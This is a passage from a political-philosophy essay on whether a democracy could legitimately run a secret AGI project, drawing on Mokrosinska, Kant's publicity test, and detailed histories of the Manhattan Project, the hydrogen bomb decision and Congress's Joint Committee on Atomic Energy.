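A government that needs to keep model weights secret doesn't therefore need to hide the AGI project, just as an army that needs to hide its troops' positions doesn't need to hide the war. Often, too, only officials have seen the evidence for a decision. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) recalls that the Bush administration argued for invading Iraq partly from classified information. It claimed that Saddam Hussein's government was developing weapons of mass destruction and had links to the terrorists who had attacked the United States, and neither claim proved true. Americans couldn't check the classified part of the case for war, but they could debate the war before it began. They couldn't debate an AGI project that was hidden from them.

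Mokrosinska's objection applies even when officials are right about the danger. Political authority rests on principles that people can state in advance and that limit what officials may do, and she argues that necessity is not such a principle. Once officials may cross a threshold in an emergency, they can treat the next unforeseen threat as a reason to lower it. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet illustrates the same problem in law by imagining a list of all the emergencies that would justify suspending normal rules. An emergency arises that isn't on the list, and the government says it is pressing enough to override the list. Mokrosinska reports that after the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French government extended its emergency powers to control unrest over a climate summit two weeks later, banning protests and putting activists under house arrest. She also quotes the political theorist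 Rahul Sagar on officials who exaggerate the need for secrecy.

Mokrosinska claims that no rule could ever limit appeals to necessity. Someone could reply that her argument shows only that limits are hard to keep, and that a legislature could add an end date and an outside reviewer. She answers that emergency laws mostly leave the executive to decide whether there is an emergency, and that judges defer to it in a crisis. This is a serious point about how governments behave, but it doesn't show that no rule could ever work.

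In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Mokrosinska doesn't conclude that officials must always let a disaster happen. She borrows the philosopher David Owen's distinction between justification and vindication. Officials justify an act with reasons that they could have given beforehand. An act without such reasons remains unjustified, but its result vindicates it if the community, all things considered, has no reason to regret it. Mokrosinska connects this with cases of "dirty hands", in which people think that an official did wrong and are glad that he did it. The leaders of a hidden AGI project that prevented a catastrophe might likewise deserve thanks, even though they had done wrong.

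She leaves open who should give this verdict. Courts might decline to punish the officials, or the public might judge them afterward. Either way, people would need the facts and the freedom to condemn what they heard. If officials hid an AGI project and already controlled its AGI when they disclosed the project, the public could still approve but might have little power to do anything else.

Mokrosinska thinks her argument also defeats Gutmann and Thompson's defense of necessary secrets, since public debate can't turn necessity into a rule. She bases legitimate secrecy on the government's authority instead. A law binds people, even those who have never read it, because a body with the right to make laws made it. She argues that a secret policy can bind them in the same way if the government stays within the limits of its authority, such as citizens' equality and privacy and the rule of law.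 Someone has to check that it does, and people can't check a program they have never heard of. So citizens may be bound by shallow secrets but not by deep ones, which is close to Thompson's conclusion. On her account, knowing that a secret exists isn't enough, because someone must also have enough access to tell whether officials have stayed within their limits.

### Closed meetings and Kant's test

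Some theorists think democracy needs some secrecy even when there is no emergency. Brian Kogelmann, in his book *Secret Government*, argues that legislators should hold much of their debate behind closed doors, especially when committees revise bills. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* explains that his reason is political equality. He thinks people's influence on a decision should depend only on things like their wish to take part, the quality of their arguments and their expertise, and not on their wealth. Lobbyists who can't watch a committee at work can't check whether a member has kept a promise, so they have less reason to pay for one. A review of the same book from the Independent Institute points out that open debates let people from different religious and cultural groups check whether anyone is representing them, a benefit that closed doors would remove.

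In *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (2017), a dissertation that Thompson supervised, Bruno treats secrecy and transparency as able to support each other, because ideals such as equality and liberty require officials to disclose information but also allow them to deliberate in private. Bruno thinks that disclosure alone often fails to deliver what its supporters promise, and so wants adversarial procedures for challenging unjustified secrecy. There is some evidence that private deliberation helps. Mokrosinska cites studies of European ministers and the Swiss parliament in which private settings encouraged compromise and better arguments.

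These arguments support hiding what people say before they decide. The law that a closed committee produces is still public. Similarly, the safety board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes might work better if its members could admit doubts about a training run in private, but that wouldn't justify hiding the board's vote, let alone its existence.

In 1795, Immanuel Kant proposed a test that rules out some secrets. He held that actions affecting other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", a maxim being the principle on which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that the principle must be able to survive disclosure, whether or not anyone has disclosed it, and that a principle that passes may still be wrong for other reasons. Police would ruin a raid on the mafia by announcing its date, but they can safely announce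 that they sometimes conduct raids without warning. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, took nearly the opposite view. He thought secrecy could make an otherwise wrong act right, and that people who believed this should keep the belief fairly quiet too.

An official who hid an AGI project because voters would stop it would fail Kant's test, since announcing that reason would let them stop it. An official who hid the model's weights to keep hostile states from copying them would pass. A harder case is the principle that a government may deny having a project whenever admitting it would endanger the country. American agencies already do something similar when they give a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists. The encyclopedia suggests that a principle allowing such responses can pass if the public has discussed the grounds for them and there are procedural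 checks. Kant's test might therefore permit a deep secret under a public rule that allows deep secrets. But by Pozen's standard, citizens who knew only the rule might not have had effective notice of the project.

The test is also easier for the powerful to pass. In Kant's own examples, a plan fails if publicity would defeat it, and a ruler whom nobody can resist may be able to publicize almost any plan without defeating it. A government that already had AGI might have little to fear from announcing what it meant to do with it. The philosopher David Luban draws a practical lesson from Kant, arguing that the best way to get officials to choose policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that those policies will become public.

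### Four questions for a secret program

One can ask four questions to judge whether citizens authorized a secret program and could hold officials accountable for it.

1. Did outsiders know that officials were hiding something? They need to have known about this program, or at least had fair warning of it. It isn't enough that they knew the government keeps secrets.
2. Could anyone outside the executive refuse? A legislator who hears about a program but can't block its money, change its terms or tell anyone else has been informed without having any control. It also matters whether that person understood enough to have a reason to refuse.
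3. Did disclosure come while people could still reverse the choice? Even disclosure within a few months may be too late if the officials have already used the weapon or handed over the power. Disclosure after ten years may be soon enough for a decision that a later government can undo.
4. Had the public or its legislature set the purpose beforehand? A vote for "defense research" gives officials much less authority over AGI than a vote to build AGI for stated uses, even if both votes supply the same amount of money.

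## The Manhattan Project: approval after the fact

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the best-known example of a democracy running an enormous project in secret. Americans learned about it only after their government bombed Hiroshima. Most told pollsters they approved, and Congress soon passed a law on atomic energy. Someone who thinks a democracy can consent afterwards can cite both as evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on who knew about the project while it could still be stopped, and on what was left to decide once it was public.

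### Who knew, and when

In October 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, the engineer who led wartime research, to find out whether an atomic bomb was possible and what it would cost. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Bush needed Roosevelt's further permission to start production, and he made policy with the chemist James Conant, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and Vice President Henry Wallace. Aschenbrenner's remark that even the vice president did not know about the project is true of Harry Truman, who took that office in January 1945, but not of Wallace.

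| When | Who found out | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Wallace, Stimson and Marshall | That a bomb might be possible |
| February 1944 | Three leaders of the House | The purpose, the science, the cost and the schedule |
| June 1944 | Four senators | Much the same |
| April 25, 1945 | President Truman, 13 days after Roosevelt's death | The full history, and the timetable for using the bomb |
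| By June 1945 | Soviet intelligence | A detailed description of the plutonium bomb |
| August 6, 1945 | The public | That the bomb existed and had destroyed its first target |

General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers ran the project from 1942. He kept its purpose secret, dividing the work so that most people on it did not know what they were making, but he could not hide the work itself. By the end of the war Oak Ridge, one of its secret sites, was the fifth-largest town in Tennessee. Its plants used a seventh of the electricity produced in the country, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010).

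### Two billion dollars in disguise

At first the War Department paid for the project with money that Congress had voted for the Corps of Engineers and for a vague budget item called "Expediting Production". By 1944 the project needed more than these funds could cover, and officials feared that Germany might be ahead. According to Groves's account, quoted in Pry (2010), *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, Stimson, Marshall and Bush then explained the project to House Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two party leaders in the House, who approved "without reservation". Groves's staff would tell Rayburn where in the next spending bill they had hidden the request, and the three leaders would tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question it. The project had spent $2.19 billion by the end of 1946.

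The senators' briefing was just as discreet. In Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the reporter Catie Edmondson says that one senator got a phone call an hour beforehand and was instructed not to tell his staff where he was going. Another, Elmer Thomas, wrote that he had never heard of nuclear fission. Edmondson read the floor debates on the 1944 bill, which contained $800 million for the bomb, and found that nobody in either chamber had asked about the money.

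Pry calls it a myth that Congress played no part in the Manhattan Project, and he is right that the army could not have got the money without the seven congressional leaders. But those leaders helped partly by stopping the other 524 members from using the same power over funding. They also could not consult anyone who might have told them whether the plan was sound.

Some members of Congress outside the circle noticed the project anyway. In 1943 Truman, then a senator, led a committee that investigated waste in military contracts, and it began asking about land near Pasco, Washington, where the army was building a plutonium plant. Stimson asked him to leave the site alone. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, he agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility, and did not learn what the site was for until he was president.

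Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, was more persistent. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), written that February by Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, describes the trouble Engel was causing. The project employed about 120,000 people, and members of Congress were hearing from constituents about waste and expensive housing. Patterson had just told another House subcommittee, in a closed session, that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee raised no objection.

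He then met Engel and two colleagues, told them that he did not know the nature of the project, and asked them not to discuss it in public. Engel replied that he had a duty to find out what the money was for and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which Patterson thought would satisfy him "for the time being". Engel eventually visited Oak Ridge, after Truman had become president. Groves wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, though Edmondson warns against taking everything Groves said at face value.

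The secrecy worked better against Congress than against the Soviet Union. Army security officers opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). But they missed the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Stalin already knew about the bomb when Truman told him on July 24 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. A defender of Groves could answer that he was hiding the bomb from Germany and Japan, neither of which discovered it.

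### Dissent inside the secret

Only people inside the project knew enough to object to using the bomb, and some of them did. On June 11, 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a report opposing a surprise attack on Japan. Franck's group proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that the United States would lose the world's trust and set off an arms race if it attacked by surprise. They also doubted that Americans who understood the weapon would want their country to be the first to use it on civilians.

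Franck carried the report to Washington but could not see Stimson and left it with an aide. By then the Interim Committee, a group Stimson had set up to advise on the bomb, had already recommended using it without warning. Its members were officials and scientific administrators. None was a sitting legislator, though James Byrnes was a former senator. Four physicists who advised the committee considered a demonstration and replied that they could not propose one likely to end the war. One member, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department, had second thoughts and urged giving Japan a few days' warning, but the plan did not change.

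Leo Szilard, who had helped write Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt about atomic research, petitioned Truman on July 17, 1945. He and 69 colleagues asked the president not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels to protect the secret, so it went to Groves. It reached Stimson's office on August 1, a week after Stimson and Marshall had issued the order to attack, and historians have found no sign that Truman read it. When Szilard tried to publish it after the war, army security officers told him that it was secret.

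Franck and Szilard did not speak for all the scientists. In a poll of 150 people at the Chicago laboratory that July, the most popular option, with 46 percent, was a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. The wording did not make clear whether the demonstration could include bombing a city. Still, before the attack, insiders had raised the main arguments that Americans would later have about Hiroshima. Their objections went to the officials whose plan they were criticizing, and they could not legally appeal to anyone else.

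### What the public learned in August 1945

On August 6 Truman announced that an American plane had bombed Hiroshima, which he called "an important Japanese Army base". The *Stimson Press Release* (1945), issued the same day, identified the project's sites and leading scientists. Six days later the army released a much longer account by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, usually called the Smyth Report. Smyth wrote in his preface that citizens were ultimately responsible for national policy and needed information to make it wisely.

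Groves had commissioned the Smyth Report partly to mark the limits of what scientists could now say in public. It explained the project's physics and organization in detail but left out the design of the bomb. It also omitted the Franck Report, Szilard's petition and the choice of targets, which readers would have needed to judge the attack. The physics was more useful to rivals, and Pry writes that the report helped the Soviet Union's program to separate uranium. Smyth also noted that wartime records had often left out the bomb for security reasons, so some evidence of what officials were thinking never existed.

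Kaplan (2023), in *A New Chilling Secret About the Manhattan Project*, reports that newly declassified papers show Groves gave Congress and the public false information about radiation, at first out of ignorance and later deliberately. In November 1945 he told a Senate committee that, as he understood it from doctors, dying of radiation was "a very pleasant way to die".

In mid-August, Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of using the atomic bomb on Japanese cities. About 85 percent approved and 10 percent disapproved. In a Roper poll for *Fortune* that autumn, nearly a quarter wished that the United States had dropped many more bombs before Japan could surrender. These answers contradicted the Franck group's guess about American opinion. However, the Gallup respondents answered as Japan was surrendering, before they had seen much reporting on what had happened to the people of Hiroshima,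 so they could judge the attack only by its apparent result.

### What Congress could still decide

The Interim Committee had also drafted a law to govern atomic energy after the war. It went to Congress as the May-Johnson bill, and Truman backed it on October 3, 1945. According to Atomic Archive, Groves, Bush and Conant testified that the proposed commission needed its sweeping powers because only government control could prevent misuse. Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected. The bill would have let military officers run the commission and would have imposed heavy penalties for breaching secrecy, and the House committee had planned very short hearings.

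The scientists organized, gave interviews and lobbied Congress, and one of the groups they formed became the Federation of American Scientists. Truman withdrew his support for the bill. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a rival bill in December 1945 after holding long hearings, and Truman signed a revised version on August 1, 1946. Within a year of learning that the project existed, people outside the government had helped defeat the army's plan for its future.

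The Atomic Energy Act gave ownership of the plants and materials to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the army on January 1, 1947. The act put technical information under special secrecy rules, as Restricted Data, and created a Joint Committee of Congress to supervise the commission. It required the president's consent each year to make bombs and let him give them to the armed forces for whatever use he thought national defense required. Congress thus wrote into law the power Truman had exercised in 1945, when he alone decided whether to use the bomb.

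By 1946, Congress could no longer decide whether the United States should be the first country to build the bomb, or whether to use it on Japan. It might in theory have voted to stop making more. But in February the public learned that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had sought atomic secrets, and the news made members more anxious to guard the bomb than to give it up. The 1946 vote was about who should manage a weapon that the country already had and expected a rival to copy, rather than whether to start building one, as a vote in 1942 would have been.

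### The agreement Congress hadn't seen

Congress also did not know that in the Quebec Agreement of August 19, 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill had promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) points out that Britain therefore formally authorized the bombings of 1945 along with the United States. This gave a British prime minister a say in the attack that Congress did not have. Atomic Archive's text of *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944) shows that in September 1944 the two leaders also rejected a proposal to tell the world about the bomb and promised to continue full atomic collaboration after Japan's defeat.

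McMahon and his colleagues didn't know about these promises when they wrote the Atomic Energy Act, which barred the commission from sharing most of its information with any foreign country, including Britain. Truman's administration knew but didn't tell Congress. McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that there would have been no such act if he had seen the agreement. According to the encyclopedia article *Quebec Agreement*, the Joint Committee learned of it on May 12, 1947. Legislators had accepted the bombings without much complaint, but the committee's members were furious that Britain had a veto over American weapons, and the two governments dropped the veto in January 1948.

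### Approval with no way to refuse

Retrospective ratification means approving a secret decision after it becomes public. Private business law has a similar idea. If an agent signs a contract without permission, the client can adopt it later, but the client must be free to reject it and normally isn't bound if he adopted it without knowing the important facts. In 1861 Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army without authority from Congress, and Congress approved this a few months later. This was a real ratification because members knew what he had done and could have refused to keep funding the larger army.

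By this standard, the approval of 1945 was weak. The Gallup poll measured opinion of the Hiroshima bombing after it had happened, so even 60 or 70 percent disapproval could not have prevented it. The government had chosen most of the facts that people heard, and Congress never voted on whether the attack was right.

Officials also understood that the project would be judged by its outcome. In March 1945 Byrnes warned Roosevelt that if it failed, it would face relentless investigation and criticism. If the bomb had not worked, the secrecy would have been the same, but Engel might have got his inquiry, and Americans would have learned about the disguised appropriations from angry congressmen. So the public mostly approved of the weapon and the end of the war, and its approval had little to do with the secrecy.

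Support for the bombings has fallen considerably since 1945. In 2015 the Pew Research Center found that 56 percent of Americans thought the bombings were justified and 34 percent did not. In Pew's 2025 survey, about a third said they were justified, about a third said they were not, and the rest were unsure. The size of the decline is uncertain because Pew's questions differ from Gallup's in 1945 and many more people in 2025 gave no opinion. Later opinion cannot cancel earlier consent, but people who treat the 1945 poll as a ratification should explain why opinion in that year settles the matter.

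The government still controls some of the evidence. Richard Hewlett said Atomic Energy Commission officials could change the official history he wrote with Oscar Anderson, *The New World* (1962). Groves commissioned a classified history in 1944, and parts of about a third of its volumes were still secret when the government put it online, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post.

The defenders' best argument, which doesn't rely on polls, is that most voters would very probably have said yes if Roosevelt could have asked them in private whether to try to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, and would have wanted him to keep it from Hitler. Congress had declared war with one dissenting vote, Americans knew that the government was developing secret weapons, and physicists had good reason to fear a German bomb. The leaders of both parties in Congress did approve the project. Vannevar Bush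 added that politicians are good at judging whom to trust, and that these leaders trusted Stimson.

This is a convincing case for starting the project in secret, but less so for the rest of it, because the reasons changed. By late 1944 American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. The army then used the weapon against Japan, which had no serious prospect of building one. As far as the record shows, nobody asked the seven leaders whether they still agreed. Voters might well have approved of using the bomb on Japan too, since the war was still killing Americans. But that was a different question, and the Franck Report shows that informed people disagreed about it.

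### The four questions

Many outsiders knew that officials were hiding something. People around Oak Ridge could see the plants, and Engel knew that the army was concealing the purpose of a very large expense. But voters in general, as Pozen noted, had no fair warning of a nuclear weapon.

Seven members of Congress knew the project's purpose and could have blocked its funding, which makes them a more serious check than the usual account suggests. But they had heard the case only from the project's supporters, and they had no part in deciding how to use the bomb. Engel was willing to refuse the money but did not know enough about what it was for.

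Disclosure came too late to affect the most important decisions, but the public debate that followed helped determine who would control atomic energy.

Congress had voted to fight a war and to spend money on "Expediting Production". No one could tell from either vote that the government meant to build a new kind of weapon, and the seven leaders had agreed not to let their colleagues ask about it.

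## The hydrogen bomb and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Unlike the seven members of Congress who knew about the Manhattan Project, the Joint Committee that Congress created in 1946 to supervise the Atomic Energy Commission had a legal right to information about the program. It also had its own staff. If a few representatives can ever examine a secret program well enough to make it legitimate for everyone else, this committee should have been able to do so. Its most important test came between October 1949 and January 1950, when President Truman had to decide whether to build the hydrogen bomb.

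### What the committee could do

The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and neither party could hold more than five of either chamber's nine seats. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and every bill mainly about atomic energy went to it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), no other permanent joint committee in modern times has had legislative power. The committee sent the same bill to both chambers, and if they passed different versions, its own members negotiated the compromise. It usually employed about 20 people, at a time when most committees could have only four professional staff and six clerks.

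The Joint Committee's powers grew during the 1950s. From 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission had to show the committee any plan to share atomic secrets with another country and then wait 30 days, which gave members time to block it. In 1954 Congress also required the Defense Department to inform the committee about its atomic work, and let the committee classify its own documents. The committee's senators also examined the president's nominees to the commission. They agreed to confirm one chairman, John McCone, only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the commission.

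Congress gave the intelligence committees it created in the 1970s the same right to information, in the same words. But each serves only one chamber, and a president can bypass most of their members by telling only the Gang of Eight, an exception the 1946 act did not allow. Congress also lost a power in 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled that it could not cancel executive decisions without passing a law. The biggest difference may be that the Joint Committee routinely insisted on hearing about decisions while they were still pending, and so took part in making them. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 called Congress's oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and suggested a joint committee on the atomic model, but Congress did not create one.

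The committee's access did little to inform other legislators. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the United States had. The military also refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept them overseas. He found out after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

### The scientists' advice

Truman announced on September 23, 1949 that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Some officials and physicists wanted to answer with a hydrogen bomb, then usually called the Super, which would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, so the main limit on the weapon's power was the difficulty of delivering it. Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, proposed a program on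 the scale of the Manhattan Project.

The Joint Committee was already pressing for better nuclear weapons. Its agenda for late September listed 23 ways to improve them, including an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb, according to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989), a history of the scientists' part in the decision. On October 10 the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez told the committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, that the Soviets might be ahead. McMahon urged them to campaign for the bomb, and a week later he wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that the work should be as urgent as the first atomic project had been.

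The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists and engineers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. The eight of its nine members who met from October 28 to 30 all opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and that it would devastate hundreds of square miles, so nobody could use it only against military targets. They disagreed about how firmly to renounce it, and wrote two annexes.

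Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted the United States never to build it, whatever the Soviets did. They warned that it could become "a weapon of genocide" and argued that America's atomic bombs were enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon evil too, but they proposed that Truman invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that cheated, even without inspectors.

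The panel also recommended telling the public. It suggested that a statement could say the bomb would get most of its energy from deuterium and describe how much it would destroy, but leave out how to ignite it and the role of tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen. Conant had asked at the start of the meeting whether the government could reveal that it was considering such a weapon. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, replied that Truman could announce it if he wished, but wrote in his diary that he doubted Truman would.

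### How Truman decided

On November 9 the commissioners split three to two against the bomb, though all five recommended a public discussion. They told Truman that the commission could not settle the question alone, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Truman then asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him.

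McMahon thought the scientists' report was "suicidal". With William Borden, his chief aide on the Joint Committee, he wrote Truman a 5,000-word letter in favor of the bomb. He saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage, and he compared disarming by example to appeasement. He later told Truman that a Democrat on the committee was threatening to denounce the president on the floor of Congress unless he approved the project. Truman answered that the best plan was for both of them to stay silent.

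By then another member of the Joint Committee had revealed the secret. On November 1 Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado mentioned the weapon on television. He had sponsored the May-Johnson bill, which included heavy penalties for breaching secrecy. Hardly anyone noticed until *The Washington Post* ran a front-page story on November 18. Truman responded by forbidding government employees and scientific advisers to speak publicly about the subject.

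Truman's order distorted the debate because it did not apply to legislators or to scientists outside the government. In January 1950, after newspaper columnists had written about the dispute, the financier Bernard Baruch, the chemist Harold Urey and Senator Tom Connally of the Joint Committee publicly supported the bomb. The men who had written the two annexes could not reply. The physicist Arthur Compton also favored the bomb but called for a full public discussion first.

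In a 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the government's internal deliberations. Truman's three advisers, Acheson, Louis Johnson and Lilienthal, met only twice because Acheson found the other two too hostile to each other. Acheson could not see why the Soviets would follow an American example of restraint. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and he had accepted their view by January 19. In a seven-minute meeting on January 31, his advisers recommended going ahead. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, they said yes, and he approved the project without reading the supporting analysis.

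That day Truman announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that he had directed the commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. He also privately ordered Lilienthal not to release any more official information without presidential approval. On March 10, before anyone knew how to make the bomb, he secretly approved preparations to produce it.

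### What the public could not hear

Before the announcement, Americans had heard almost nothing about the scientists' moral case or their doubts about the weapon's value. Lee DuBridge, one of the six who signed the majority annex, calculated that each hydrogen bomb would use enough material for about eight atomic bombs, and that 30 atomic bombs could probably destroy any realistic target just as well. Conant wanted to spend more on conventional forces in Europe. No one publicly advocated Fermi and Rabi's pledge.

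Some of this information deserved protection. The Soviets could have learned about American production from DuBridge's calculation, and the size of the stockpile was so secret that George Kennan, the State Department's senior planner, did not know it. But the moral objection contained no secrets, and neither did the proposed pledge, since Truman had already told the world that the United States knew about the Soviet test. Oppenheimer said on television in February that the facts citizens needed were of little use to an enemy.

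Even some opponents of the hydrogen bomb had wanted to avoid a public debate. Hans Bethe feared that one would push the Soviets into a race. Leo Szilard, who had petitioned Truman about using the atomic bomb on Japan, thought Americans were not ready to judge the issue until their government had reassessed its relations with Moscow and made a generous peace offer.

Robert Bacher, a former commissioner, and the General Advisory Committee's members thought an open debate might have changed the decision. The polls that Galison and Bernstein cite give this view some support. Around the time of the announcement, 73 percent of Americans approved of trying to make the bomb and 18 percent disapproved, but about half also wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviets first. By March, after weeks of public argument, opinion had moved toward negotiation, with 68 percent wanting to try for international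 control before going ahead, although most expected the attempt to fail. Truman secretly moved toward production that same month.

There are good reasons to doubt that Truman would have renounced the bomb, however. Congress wanted it, many representatives cheered the announcement, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs had just confessed to giving the Soviets atomic secrets. Soviet scientists seem to have gone ahead without hesitation. The physicist Herbert York later argued that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test and still caught up in time. His article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* concludes that the American scientists' advice was basically correct. Bundy finds York's technical argument persuasive, but doubts that any president could have survived the political damage if the Soviets had built the weapon first.

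His own complaint is that Truman never got to consider a third choice. The United States could have proposed that neither country test a hydrogen bomb, and could have monitored Soviet compliance from outside the Soviet Union. Fermi and Rabi had suggested something close to this, but Truman's advisers never had it studied. It could have prevented the weapon only if the two governments had agreed before the first test, and Stalin might well have refused. Still, a public debate would probably have forced officials to explain why they would not ask him, and I find no sign that anyone in the secret debate explained this.

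### Overseers who became advocates

The scholars Green and Rosenthal concluded in 1961 that the Joint Committee's essential quality was a "positive sense of mission". Its members wanted more weapons and more nuclear power. The committee was fairly passive until 1949, when it began pushing the cautious Atomic Energy Commission to expand its programs. It also defended the commission when other legislators criticized its spending. Congress received one bill from the Joint Committee, where separate House and Senate committees might have offered alternatives. Few other members of Congress knew enough to object, and the committee often settled policy in private negotiations with the executive branch.

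Some people on the committee worried about this too. In 1960 Representative Craig Hosmer said he sometimes could not tell which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. Symington was shocked by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who was promoting nuclear-powered ships. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished it the next year.

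The most troubling episode involved Borden, who in 1950 wanted to fill vacancies at the commission with supporters of the hydrogen bomb. In 1953, after leaving the committee's staff, he accused Oppenheimer of probably being a Soviet agent. The accusation led to a hearing, and Oppenheimer lost his security clearance as a result. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* records that the commission's lawyer used the secret majority annex to question Oppenheimer. A scientist who saw this would have had good reason to be careful about giving unwelcome advice, even in confidence.

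The Joint Committee's defenders can point out that it got more information out of the executive branch than almost any committee before or since. When Strauss became the commission's chairman in 1953 and withheld information, claiming that he owed the president confidential advice, Senator Clinton Anderson led a long fight against him. The committee also published hearings on nuclear waste and the health effects of nuclear energy. Soon after Truman's announcement, it printed background material on the bomb and on arms control, although he had already made his decision. Admirers credited the committee with saving the first nuclear submarine from the navy's hostility, with most of the progress in civilian nuclear power, and even with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb.

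Admirers see that last item as an achievement, while critics see it as evidence of bias. Members of Congress are entitled to support a weapon, and most voters, judging by the polls, agreed with them in this case. The harm arose because the committee combined strong support for the bomb with a near monopoly on information. Few of the well-informed members had doubts, and legislators who did could not learn enough to press them. Committee members could also serve indefinitely without giving up their seats on other committees, so the membership changed slowly. Congress could reduce this danger in a committee for an AGI project by limiting members' terms and reserving some seats for skeptics.

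### Dahl on guardianship

In 1953, when the committee was near the height of its power, the political theorist Robert Dahl was concerned in *Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process* that secrecy had left atomic policy to a very small group, largely outside normal democratic politics. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he challenged the strongest justification for such guardianship, that nuclear questions are too difficult for ordinary citizens.

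Dahl argued that guardians would need technical competence to predict what a weapon would do, and moral competence, which means understanding what is worth pursuing and being disposed to pursue it for everyone's benefit. Physicists and generals have a special claim only to technical competence. Technical knowledge cannot settle how many civilian deaths a country may threaten to prevent a war, or how large a risk of disaster it should accept in exchange for more security.

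The hydrogen bomb fits his argument well. Fermi spoke in favor of exploring the bomb on a Saturday and the next day signed the annex calling it evil, though the physics had not changed. Edward Teller, the bomb's most persistent champion, wrote in March 1950 that the American people and their representatives should decide whether to build it, but Truman had already made the decision.

The best reply is that this was ordinary representative government, not guardianship. Truman and McMahon were elected politicians who listened to experts and overruled some of them. People delegate decisions to surgeons and generals without giving up the right to run their own lives, and they can reasonably delegate decisions about weapons too. Moral judgment also needs facts. Whether a pledge with Stalin was wise depended on whether the United States could detect a test, so citizens who lacked that information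 had no advantage over officials who had it.

Dahl accepted delegation, provided that the people keep final control and can take the decision back. That condition weakens the reply, because voters could have removed Truman's party from office but could not judge how he had used his authority without hearing the arguments he had rejected. The scientists' proposed public statement suggests that the government could have given voters much of what they needed without revealing how to make the bomb. Dahl's remedy included advice from assemblies of citizens chosen by lot.

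### The four questions

Outsiders knew in general terms what officials were hiding. The 1946 act was public, and the public knew that the commission made atomic weapons in secret. The possibility of a much larger bomb was a deeper secret, but Edwin Johnson's remark and the newspaper stories made it public before Truman decided.

The Joint Committee could have refused to support the hydrogen bomb. Congress almost always followed the committee when its members agreed, so a bill to delay the bomb would have had a real chance if they had wanted one. McMahon also knew about the scientists' objections. But most of the committee wanted the bomb sooner than Truman did, so he did not need to persuade them.

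The public learned of the decision while it could still be reversed. The first test took place on November 1, 1952, 33 months after the decision was announced. Voters had elected a new Congress in between, but they still lacked official information about the costs and alternatives. Three days after the test, they elected a new president. Someone had suggested postponing the test until after the election, but Truman thought that would let politics interfere with national security.

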